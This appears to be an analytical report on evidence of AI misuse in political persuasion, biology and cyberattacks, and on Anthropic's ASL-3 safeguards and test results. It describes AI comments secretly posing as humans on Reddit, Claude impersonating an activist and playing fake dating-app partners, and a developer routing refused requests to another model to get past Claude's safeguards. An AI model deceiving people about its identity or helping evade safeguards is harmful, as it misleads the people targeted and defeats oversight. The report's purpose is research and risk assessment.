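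AI-written text would be easier to distribute than a conversation, but the evidence is mixed on whether it is less persuasive. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two randomised trials with 811 and 838 Americans. Chatbots did about as well as fixed text and as human persuaders given an incentive to succeed, and the effects lasted a month. But in the much larger British experiments, conversation was more persuasive than a written message. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI could beat even expert human persuaders in written conversations, so lack of skill is unlikely to limit a campaign's chatbot.

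The problem of reach would largely disappear if the chatbot already had an audience. Bailey and Torres note that people increasingly use AI models in place of search engines. A company that gave its popular assistant a political slant would not have to persuade anyone to start a conversation. The cost study considered campaigns that use their own chatbots, so its reassuring conclusion doesn't cover this case.

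### From stated views to actions

By 2026 researchers had begun to measure what people do after talking to a chatbot. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. Each participant talked to an AI model for about seven minutes. For most, the model argued for a real petition on a subject such as voting reform or the treatment of pigs. The control group discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling. People who wanted to sign the petition had to enter their name and email address on a separate website.

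The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. Participants in the first experiment also gave an average of 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

These are large effects on real actions, but the control group was given no argument for the petition, so a leaflet or a volunteer might have produced some of the same increase. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their effects were similar to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages in earlier randomised experiments. Those experiments used very different petitions and populations, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how much AI adds.

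Changes in attitude were a poor guide to changes in behaviour, which is the more important finding for the earlier studies. The first experiment tested 15 combinations of model and type of conversation. The combinations that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18.

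Neither figure is precise, because there are so few combinations to compare. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval from −0.47 to 0.55 for the first correlation and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible. The strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

Giving people facts about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing attitudes, as in the 2025 studies, but it increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. Letting the model choose freely among all the techniques increased them the most, by 23.7 points.

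One likely reason is that the two effects occurred in different people. Attitudes changed mainly among those who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did. Similarly, in the American experiment in the Nature study, chatbots made supporters of the candidate they promoted say they were more likely to vote, but didn't significantly discourage opponents from voting. A safety test that measures only attitudes could therefore miss a model that is very good at getting sympathisers to act. This gap matters for rules such as the EU's, which cover manipulation of behaviour as well as beliefs.

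Signing a petition is still a much smaller step than changing a vote. It takes a minute and comes straight after the conversation, whereas people vote in private, perhaps weeks later, after hearing from the other side. The participants were also paid to talk to the AI, and there is much less evidence from people who never volunteered for a study. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people to engage may be a bigger obstacle for AI persuasion than finding the right technique, which agrees with the cost study.

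## Persuasion attempts outside recruited samples

Everyone in the survey experiments on candidates had agreed to take part in a study. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part, by posting AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Neither the users nor the moderators knew about the experiment.

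### The Reddit experiment

VIVE POST-WAVE's *The Secret AI Experiment That Fooled Reddit Users* (2025) reports that researchers picked 1,061 posts at random, had AI models reply while posing as people, and compared their success rate with that of humans. They measured success by the forum's "Deltas", which the writer of a post can award to comments that change or significantly challenge their view. The Decoder reports that the researchers posted 1,783 AI comments and received 137 Deltas.

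To make the comments more persuasive, the researchers had a second AI system search each poster's history for clues to their age, race, gender, location and politics, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. Some of the AI accounts also posed as people with invented backgrounds, including a rape survivor and a Black opponent of the Black Lives Matter movement.

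This design avoids several weaknesses of survey experiments. The posters were on Reddit for their own reasons, could ignore the AI's comments, and could also read other people's replies. They awarded Deltas in public, without a researcher asking them to. The accounts also had to get past Reddit's defences, as a real propagandist's would. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive, unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* reports that spam filters eventually hid 21 of the 34 accounts from other users.

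PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reported that the AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones. That ratio depends on how the researchers counted successes. The AI earned a Delta for 7.7% of its comments (137 ÷ 1,783), but if no post produced more than one Delta, it succeeded on 12.9% of posts (137 ÷ 1,061). The human success rate has to be calculated in the same unit. Human commenters also choose which posts to answer, and some write only a careless line. It would be fairer to compare the AI with skilled people paid to answer a second random set of posts.

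The people who received the comments were unusual because they had asked for counterarguments. A Delta can also mean that a comment made somebody think without getting them to switch sides, and it doesn't show whether any change lasted.

Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers disclosed it and sent them a link to a draft of the results. The moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation" of people who had not consented. Anyone reading the forum could see the comments, so they could also have harmed people who never posted. One account posted an argument that people born with severe disabilities should be killed, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

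Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but said the principal investigator had received a warning. Reddit began making formal legal demands. The researchers abandoned the study after the backlash, so the results come from an unpublished draft.

Labelling each AI comment would change what an experiment measured, because a propagandist wouldn't reveal that an AI had written it. But researchers could keep much of the realism and still get consent by asking forum members to accept a few unlabelled AI comments at some point in the next year, then randomly choosing which volunteers' posts received them. The volunteers would be more suspicious than ordinary users, at least at first.

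The moderators, who had helped more than a dozen research teams before, pointed to OpenAI's safer approach of testing its models on an archive of the forum's old discussions. That deceived nobody, but the author of an archived post can't respond to a new argument, so somebody else has to judge whether it would have persuaded them.

### How investigators grade influence operations

Propagandists already use AI on people who haven't consented. They have little reason to run controlled experiments or publish the results, so investigators have to judge the impact from outside. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes nine influence operations that used Claude. Their operators included government officials, state media, firms that sell influence to clients, and an exiled opposition movement.

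Anthropic and OpenAI grade such operations on the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads on six levels. A Category One operation stays within one community on one platform. A Category Two operation is active on several platforms but shows little sign that real people picked it up, while a Category Three operation shows some sign that they did. The highest categories require much broader public attention or an effect on policy.

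Anthropic graded eight of its nine cases, placing one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. In October 2026 OpenAI gave its first Category Five rating, to a Russian operation in Latin America, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The table compares that operation with four of Anthropic's cases.

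| Operation | Main use of AI | Category | Evidence of spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets | One | Stayed among fake accounts and local influencers on one platform |
| A French advertising agency's fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Two | Little visible engagement |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Three | Matching videos on several platforms |
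| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Scripts and posts for daily output | Four | FM radio, Telegram channels and local news outlets |
| Russian campaign in Latin America | Mostly reports to the operators' superiors | Five | A European politician's public response |

The amount of AI-written material doesn't determine the grade. In the Latin American case, the operators said they had posed as a Peruvian education authority and asked schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Second World War-era Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one event took place, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). A Polish report about the event then prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning Bandera's supporters from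 entry.

OpenAI mostly did not see these operators use its models to write campaign content, so the Category Five rating describes the reach of the whole operation, not what AI added to it. A person could easily have written the email to the schools. The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their internal reports are poor evidence unless outside sources confirm them.

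Operations that reached large audiences usually reached them through established media. Anthropic found that material had the widest genuine reach when state media distributed it. OpenAI, which has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, found that those placing content in real news outlets tended to reach further than those relying on fake accounts.

Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that an Iranian operation placed nearly 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. Its social media comments attracted few likes or replies. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two.

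AI may have helped the operation get its articles published. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago such an operation would have struggled much more to produce writing that legitimate outlets would publish. This is his judgement, and nobody has tested how many of the articles editors would have accepted if they had been written without AI.

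### Why views and shares don't measure beliefs

Some view counts are fake. A Turkish company used Claude to build an election platform for Malaysia that controlled about 1,000 false accounts and let its operator choose how many artificial views each target received. One request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. Follower counts can also mislead. In another operation, OpenAI found a supposed news account with 17,000 followers. It had posted under a different name for three days in 2014, then gone silent until 2024. The operators had probably acquired an old account along with its followers.

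Even a genuine view doesn't show that a reader changed their mind. They may already agree with a false story, disbelieve it or share it to mock it. Antoniuk notes that some claims from the Latin American campaign spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. Those responses increase a story's reach, but they also expose people to the correction.

The news site CyberScoop calls engagement from people outside a campaign an "imperfect but important indicator" of impact. It is most useful for ruling out large effects, because a post that almost nobody saw can't have changed many minds. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described Chinese accounts that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. OpenAI is raising money to build data centres, so it has an interest in discrediting that argument, but it found no meaningful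 spread beyond the campaign's own activity and did not claim that opinion had shifted.

The same reasoning fails for private conversations. In one of Anthropic's Category Two cases, people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and then talk to his contacts as if it were him. Those conversations generated no public views or shares, yet of all these cases they most closely resemble the chatbot conversations that changed people's opinions in experiments. A scale based on public spread could therefore give a low grade to the most persuasive use of AI.

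The grades are also less consistent than the numbered categories imply. OpenAI's description of Category Three requires some sign of a genuine audience, but Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in that category despite finding no evidence that its content had reached an audience beyond the accounts that posted it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) put a fake research institute at the lower end of Category Three. Most of the institute's posts received few views, though its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the credible-looking institution that the operators had built was more notable than its reach.

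Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement. This is reassuring about those operations, but it doesn't show what AI propaganda can achieve, because Anthropic often sees operations while people are still preparing them and stopped several before they could build an audience. The known cases may also overrepresent careless operators. OpenAI reports that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises running open-weight models on local machines, where AI companies can't monitor their use.

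### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

Election advertising is easier to track because campaigns pay to show it. The Wesleyan Media Project found that American campaigns and other groups had spent at least $80 million on at least 164 AI-generated or AI-enhanced ads by 4 September 2026 (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). By mid-October, it had found 220 ads and at least $137 million in spending (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026).

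After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put the total at $187 million, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. The multiple is so large because spending in 2024 was close to zero. It implies a 2024 total of about $62,000, a tenth of the average spending per ad in the October count.

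These totals depend on somebody recognising that an ad used AI. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of the AI campaign videos in one analysis carried no disclosure. Researchers have therefore probably missed some AI ads. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute the missing labels to a patchwork of state laws.

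The money spent on ads made with AI paid for showing them, which campaigns would have had to do anyway. If a campaign spends $1 million on airtime for an ad with an AI-generated background, but would otherwise have spent the same amount showing an ad with stock footage, AI may have saved some production costs without changing any votes.

At the cost study's rate of $100 per persuaded voter for traditional methods, $187 million would persuade 1.87 million voters, but most of that effect, if it existed, would come from advertising in general. AI's contribution depends on whether the AI ads worked better than the ads they replaced, and they may have worked worse. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites growing evidence that AI ads can backfire, partly because Americans distrust AI.

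Audience figures don't show whether AI ads persuade people either. One group's AI ads about the Texas Senate race gained roughly 1.4 million impressions on Facebook, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. An impression is one appearance on a screen, so one person can account for many. Less than two weeks before the vote, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the ads' electoral and social impact was still unknown.

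To measure the effect of AI-made ads, a campaign could divide a list of voters at random into three groups. One would see an AI-made ad, another a conventional ad with the same message, and the third no ad. The difference between the first two groups would show what AI added, and the difference between the second and third would show the effect of conventional advertising. Random assignment is needed because campaigns spend more where they expect a close race, so comparing places with many AI ads to places with few would not reveal the ads' effect.

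The groups would have to be very large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a percentage point, when about half of each group would vote a certain way, each group needs roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 157,000 people.

An effect of half a percentage point is enough to decide a close race but far too small for an ordinary poll to detect. American voter records make it feasible to measure effects this small on turnout, but measuring them on vote choice would take enormous surveys or randomising whole precincts.

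### From documented cases to elections

The strongest evidence of real effects involves small numbers of people. Some Reddit users publicly credited AI comments with changing or challenging their views, and editors published articles attributed to nonexistent Iranian journalists. A Peruvian school apparently held an event after a forged request, although AI may not have been involved. All of these people were deceived about who was writing to them. The editor and school cases show that false identities can get past gatekeepers, which is different from changing a voter's mind.

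Estimates of votes won by AI are still extrapolations. They multiply an effect measured in paid participants by the size of the audience, on the assumption that the effect also applies to people who encounter AI in daily life. The Reddit experiment gives some support to this assumption, but only for people who had invited strangers to change their minds.

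## Why the three fields produce different evidence

Nobody has measured how many votes AI has changed, confirmed an AI-assisted biological attack, or worked out how many recorded cyberattacks would have failed without AI. Some of these gaps come from the nature of the harms, and no study is likely to close them. Others exist because companies, governments and researchers have not looked or have not published what they found.

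### How often attacks happen

Biological attacks were extremely rare in the decades before people could ask AI models for help. According to *Going Viral*, an analysis of bioterrorism after COVID-19, the Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 terrorist events between 1970 and 2019, of which only 38 involved biological weapons. *Bioterrorism* counts 33 attacks in the same database over the same years. By comparison, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre handled 429 cyber incidents in a single year.

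Broader definitions give higher counts. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found 123 biological events between 1990 and 2020, or about four a year, in a database that includes plans and threats as well as attacks. That count excludes attacks by states and crimes without an ideological motive. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives about one bioterrorism incident a year from 1972 to 2014. It also cites estimates of 0.35 to 3.5 a year for bioterrorism and ordinary crimes with biological agents.

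Most of these events did little damage. The 33 attacks in *Bioterrorism* caused nine deaths and 806 injuries. Of those injuries, 751 came from one attack in 1984, when the Rajneeshee cult contaminated salad bars in Oregon to keep people from voting in a local election. The series that Tin and colleagues used starts later and has 19 deaths but only 59 injuries. *Going Viral* reports no evidence of a successful mass-casualty attack with a contagious agent.

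These rates determine how much researchers can learn from counting incidents. If cyberattacks are independent and occur at a constant rate, a country that averages 100 a month will rarely have fewer than about 80 or more than about 120. If AI doubled that average to 200, one month of complete counts would show the change.

Now suppose AI doubles the rate of serious biological attacks from one in 20 years to one in 10. Under the same assumptions, the probability of a decade with no attack is

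e^(−10/20) ≈ 0.61 at the old rate, and e^(−10/10) ≈ 0.37 at the new one.

A quiet decade would favour "no change" by only about 1.6 to 1, so someone who started out thinking the two rates equally likely should end the decade 62% confident that nothing had changed. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take 60 quiet years.

A single attack would be weak evidence that the rate had doubled. The probability of exactly one attack in a decade is 0.30 at the old rate and 0.37 at the doubled rate, a ratio of only 1.2 to 1. Investigators would learn far more from the attacker's computer than from the count.

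There are no known mass-casualty attacks with contagious agents, and the rate of one every 20 years is only an illustration. Even at that rate, there would be an 8% chance of seeing none between 1970 and 2019. Small incidents have been much more frequent, and researchers could detect a doubling in them much sooner, since a decade would bring about 20 instead of 10. But 51 of the 123 events that Tin and colleagues counted involved ricin, a poison from castor beans that doesn't spread between people, so a rise in ricin plots would be weak evidence about engineered viruses.

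None of the assumptions holds exactly. One flaw in popular software can set off hundreds of cyberattacks at once, which makes the counts vary more. Reporting is also incomplete. If victims report 60% of attacks instead of 30%, the recorded number doubles even though the actual number hasn't changed. Tin and colleagues warn that their database may over-represent countries with well-established news media.

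Attack counts also don't measure changes in severity. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models nine attack scenarios using the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per attack. In its models, AI adds to risk through all four factors, though the paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. If total harm is the product of these factors and AI raises each by 19%, harm doubles (1.19⁴ ≈ 2), while the total number of attempts rises by only 42% (1.19² ≈ 1.42).

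In persuasion, attempts are common, but there is no obvious unit to count. In one fraud case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, a China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played invented people. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. An analyst could count the whole operation as one incident, or count each person contacted or each message sent.

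### Who can see what

Victims, security firms, national agencies and AI companies all keep records of cyberattacks, so they can check their records against one another's. But the known cases probably include too much extortion and too little espionage, because extortionists have to contact their victims to get paid, while spies try to stay hidden. The Russian group in Anthropic's report, for example, took over WhatsApp accounts and suppressed the read receipts so that the owners wouldn't notice somebody copying their messages.

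In biology, the relevant knowledge is split between governments and AI companies. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that governments have special knowledge of hostile groups' plans and intentions. A year later, the company wrote that AI providers can see real-world use of their models that governments cannot. Both claims are plausible, but chat records and intelligence files may not show what happened in a laboratory.

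AI companies also can't always see users' chats. The platform in the chikungunya case used a service that keeps no record of users' content. Its developer also sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, and added an automatic test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Stricter filters can therefore reduce the number of suspicious projects Anthropic records, even if the research continues, because users may take refused requests elsewhere.

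In political persuasion, an AI company may see somebody write a message, and a social media platform may see who views it. Outside researchers need the platform's data to connect the two, and they have lost some access to it. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers and journalists had used to track how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. The EU's Digital Services Act now lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms. This data could greatly improve estimates of how many people see AI propaganda, but it would not improve estimates of how many believe it.

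### Which outcomes researchers may test

Researchers can test something close to the real outcome in cyber, using closed networks, and in persuasion, using volunteers. Biologists have to use substitutes, and their choice of substitute affects the result. In Anthropic's planning trials, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude 4 models scored much higher and made fewer critical errors than those with only the internet. Anthropic calls such trials "imperfect proxies" because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence.

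Anthropic had also run a small laboratory pilot in 2024. It found no sign that AI helped, but all eight participants did surprisingly well, including those without AI. The company suggested that hands-on skill might be less of a barrier than many people thought. Active Site's later trial, in which few novices completed the core sequence, suggested the opposite. The pilot's tasks were probably too basic to reveal the barrier, and eight participants were too few to detect a benefit from AI unless it was very large.

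### Visible harm and readable intent

A cyberattack often leaves records on the victim's computers, but a biological attack might not look like an attack. Chikungunya, for example, circulates naturally, and Anthropic points out that investigators would struggle to tell a deliberate release from an ordinary outbreak. The virus would also carry no trace of a chatbot's help in planning the attack.

The harm from political persuasion is even harder to see, because ballots are secret and voters may not know which message changed their minds. Fraud is easier to measure because payments leave records. Users of the dating apps, for example, bought coins to keep chatting, so records of those purchases could show how much money each person lost.

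News reports reflect these differences in visibility. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents drawn from the news, puts cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm in one category, with no separate figure for biology. That category accounts for 18% of incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up another 12%, and false or misleading information 11%. These percentages can't show whether cyberattacks are more common than manipulation, because journalists can report only what somebody noticed.

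Intent is usually easier to judge in a cyberattack, because investigators can ask the computer's owner whether the intruder had permission. The intruder's actions alone may not show intent. For example, an attacker linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the same attacker had broken into and extorted.

In biology, permission doesn't show that work is peaceful, since a government may approve both vaccine research and a secret weapons programme. Anthropic's cases on conventional weapons are a useful comparison because the company investigated them with much the same kind of evidence. In one, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group split its work between sessions to hide its purpose, but it also test-fired a rocket and returned within hours to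 find out why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic could infer the purpose because a long-range ballistic missile has few peaceful uses. Purpose is harder to infer from research on how a virus evades the immune system, because that research has many peaceful uses.

Trying to change somebody's vote is legal, so investigators of influence operations look for deception instead. Deception can also be hard for the AI company to detect. The instructions for the dating-app characters resembled those for an ordinary role-playing or companion app, and no single conversation showed that the studio had advertised its users as human.

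### Whether disclosure explains the differences

The evidence might differ less between the fields if companies and governments studied and published the same things in each. The dates of disclosure give this some support. By October 2026, OpenAI had been exposing covert influence operations for two and a half years. Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025, the last on GTG-1002, but it published no biological cases until September 2026.

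Anthropic discovered the chikungunya and bird flu projects in May 2026, so publication wasn't especially slow. It found no such projects earlier, but it may have missed some. Tests had shown that its 2025 models could give experts little help with dangerous research, so it had less reason to look for misuse by experts.

Anthropic also discloses less about each biological case. It named China, Russia and Yemen in its weapons cases but no countries or institutions in the biological ones. Volz reports that Anthropic chose to withhold the names partly because it was unsure of the scientists' aims, which are difficult to judge in biology.

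Selective publication can bias the evidence in either direction. Companies and governments withhold biological results that could help an attacker, which may make the public evidence too reassuring. Anthropic selects "notable and novel" cases for its reports, which may make misuse look more sophisticated than it usually is. The reports may also stop covering the most widespread kinds of misuse, because a method of attack is no longer novel once it becomes common.

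Historical terrorism records are a good test of how much of the difference in evidence comes from what AI companies disclose, because those companies had no say in what was recorded. The records list 38 biological attacks. If the compilers had missed 99 of every 100 biological attacks but no other terrorist events, the true number would be 3,800, still less than 2% of the total. More openness from AI companies might reveal many more suspicious projects, but it would be very unlikely to show that biological attacks are as common as cyberattacks.

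Cyber uplift trials should be easier to run than trials in biology, so the lack of them is better explained by researchers' choices than by difficulty. Researchers may have felt less need for an experiment because they had so many real attacks to study.

### Which gaps researchers could close

A randomised trial with security testers would give the missing comparison for cyberattacks. Researchers could count attempts by putting thousands of decoy computers online and recording each month how many intruders behave like AI agents. The count wouldn't depend on victims reporting attacks, and it would include attacks that would fail against real organisations. It would miss spies who choose their targets carefully and agents that imitate human behaviour.

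In biology, researchers could repeat the laboratory trial with current models and more people. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the internet group's success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, each group would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ 0.066² ≈ 317 people.

That is roughly four times the size of Active Site's trial. If costs rose in proportion, the larger trial would cost about $8 million, which leading AI companies could easily afford between them. Easier tasks would reduce the number of participants needed, but they would also be less like making a weapon. If 20% of the internet group could finish the tasks, about 80 people per group would be enough to detect a doubling of that rate.

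An outside body could also search several AI companies' records for requests involving dual-use biology, using one definition for all the companies and including requests from scientists in permitted countries. It could publish totals without naming anyone. Such a search could trace requests across different companies' models, which no single company can do. It would still miss requests to open-weight models run on private machines and to services that keep no records.

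For persuasion, a randomised comparison of AI-made and conventional ads could measure effects on turnout. A simpler study would record, with consent, the political content that a representative panel of volunteers sees over several months. That would show how often ordinary people encounter AI propaganda, although unlabelled AI text would still be hard to detect.

Researchers can't rerun a past election without AI or recover how each person voted. Outside researchers can't determine the purpose of a secret weapons programme from chat records alone, and they can't make its managers tell the truth. No one can wait 60 years to find out whether AI has doubled the rate of a rare catastrophe, so decisions about that risk will have to rely on evidence from earlier steps, such as what models can do and how much they help people.

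By early December 2026, the evidence in the three fields stood as follows.

| Kind of evidence | Cyberattacks | Biology | Persuasion | What could still improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Many; newest models solve the hardest UK test range | Many; expert-level answers, weaker choice of next experiment | Little used; studies measure effects on people | Harder and more realistic tests |
| Uplift trial | None among the main evidence | Large gains on computer tasks; no clear gain in the laboratory | Comparisons with human persuaders and ordinary campaigning | A cyber trial; a larger laboratory trial with current models |
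| Survey experiment | Not applicable | Not applicable | Many; clear short-term effects | Longer follow-up and competing messages |
| Field experiment | None among the main evidence | Unethical with a dangerous pathogen | One abandoned Reddit experiment without consent | Consenting volunteers; randomised ads |
| Incident | Many, some with confirmed victims | No confirmed attack; five cases of suspicious research | Deceived editors and forum users; no measured effect on votes | Fuller reporting; proof of intent may stay out of reach |
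| Threat-intelligence report | Many, from companies and governments | One company, since September 2026 | Several; grades measure spread, not belief | One search method across companies |
| Trend series | Model scores and attack counts; AI's share unknown | Model scores; too few serious attacks for a trend | Spending on AI ads; no count of opinions changed | Decoy computers; records of what volunteers see |

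## Company safety rules for biology and persuasion

In spring 2025, two AI companies made opposite decisions about harms that nobody had yet measured. In April, OpenAI said it would stop testing new models for persuasion before release. In May, Anthropic put stronger safeguards against biological weapons on Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model needed them. Each company was following its own rules. Such rules rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a company has said it will apply stronger safeguards.

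### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Before it activated ASL-3, it had released all its models under ASL-2, which includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches the ASL-3 threshold if it could substantially help people with only a basic scientific or technical education acquire, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

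Under the policy summarised in Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company must apply the stronger safeguards if a model has reached this threshold, or if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below it.

Under ASL-3, separate AI models check users' messages and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of content, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also pays people who report ways around these filters and uses more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. The filters block some harmless requests and moderately increase computing costs. Anthropic can remove them if it later concludes that the model is below the threshold.

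The decision came before the evidence was complete. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2, Anthropic resolved to give its next leading model the stronger safeguards whether or not it needed them, partly to gain practice in running them. Tests on Opus 4 then strengthened the case. Anthropic published these results in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release:

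| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with novices | Uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable; 5 times or more a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out ASL-3; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | The experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, as Sonnet 3.7 had been |
| Questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
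| Designing DNA that passes suppliers' safety checks | A workable design that passes several checks | None |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level or better on all four | Three of four |
| Conversations with biodefence experts | No fixed line | Substantially more risk at some steps, but still critical errors |

Opus 4 crossed the threshold on only two of these tests. One was the Virology Capabilities Test, but Sonnet 3.7 had already crossed that threshold, and Anthropic had released Sonnet 3.7 without the stronger safeguards. The other was the first virology task, where the 83% is the best of five attempts.

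In the planning trial, Opus 4's result was within the acceptable limit. Participants averaged 25% with only the internet, 42% with the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% with Opus 4. Anthropic nevertheless judged Opus 4's result too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3, while Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2.

The size of the trial makes this reasonable. Each group had only 8 to 10 people, and Anthropic gives a spread of 13 percentage points for both the internet group and the Opus 4 group. If those figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the standard error of each average is about 4.3 points. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is then

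√((4.3/63)² + (4.3/25)²) ≈ 0.19,

which gives an approximate 95% interval for the uplift from 1.7 to 3.6 times. That includes 2.8, so the trial could not show that Opus 4's uplift was acceptable. The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives 1.2 to 2.5 times, entirely below the line. If Anthropic's figures are standard errors instead, both intervals are much wider and the trial clears neither model.

### Weak evidence of danger

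In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), Ho and Berg of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found the thresholds puzzling. The internet group scored 25%, so an uplift of five times would mean a score of 125%. Anthropic's alternative threshold was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also out of reach, since only 75 points remained. Unless scores can exceed 100%, no model could have reached the level of significant added risk in this trial.

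Ho and Berg reviewed eight companies' tests and concluded that the tests do not provide strong evidence that AI can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. The tests largely leave out hands-on skill and access to a laboratory, and outsiders know too little about most of them to judge their quality. Ho and Berg still considered Anthropic's caution "largely justified".

These conclusions are compatible because the tests are more informative when a model fails. A model that can't answer basic virology questions probably won't help a novice much, but one that answers them better than experts may or may not help. By 2025 the leading models were passing most of the public tests, so the tests offered little reassurance. Anthropic would have done nothing in response to the same results if its rule had required proof of danger.

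The later laboratory trial did not settle the matter either. The top of its interval for uplift was 2.62 times, just below the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the 2.8 figure applied to written plans, while the trial used harmless laboratory tasks. Participants could use Opus 4 among other models, and Anthropic had a more capable model by the time the results came out.

A "cannot rule out" standard also works only for companies that test their models. Ho and Berg counted ten biological tests for Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and listed a trial only for Anthropic, evidently leaving out older ones such as OpenAI's 2024 trial with GPT-4. A company that runs no tests has not ruled out any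 risk, but without such a policy it has no obligation to add safeguards.

### Biological findings in 2026

Newer models have made it harder to rule out the risk. *RSP Evaluations*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 57% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 48% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22% for experts. In a virology planning trial, people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, down from 6.6 with Opus 4.6, so most of their plans would still have failed. Like Opus 4 a year earlier, Mythos Preview could not reliably design DNA that both worked and passed suppliers' safety checks.

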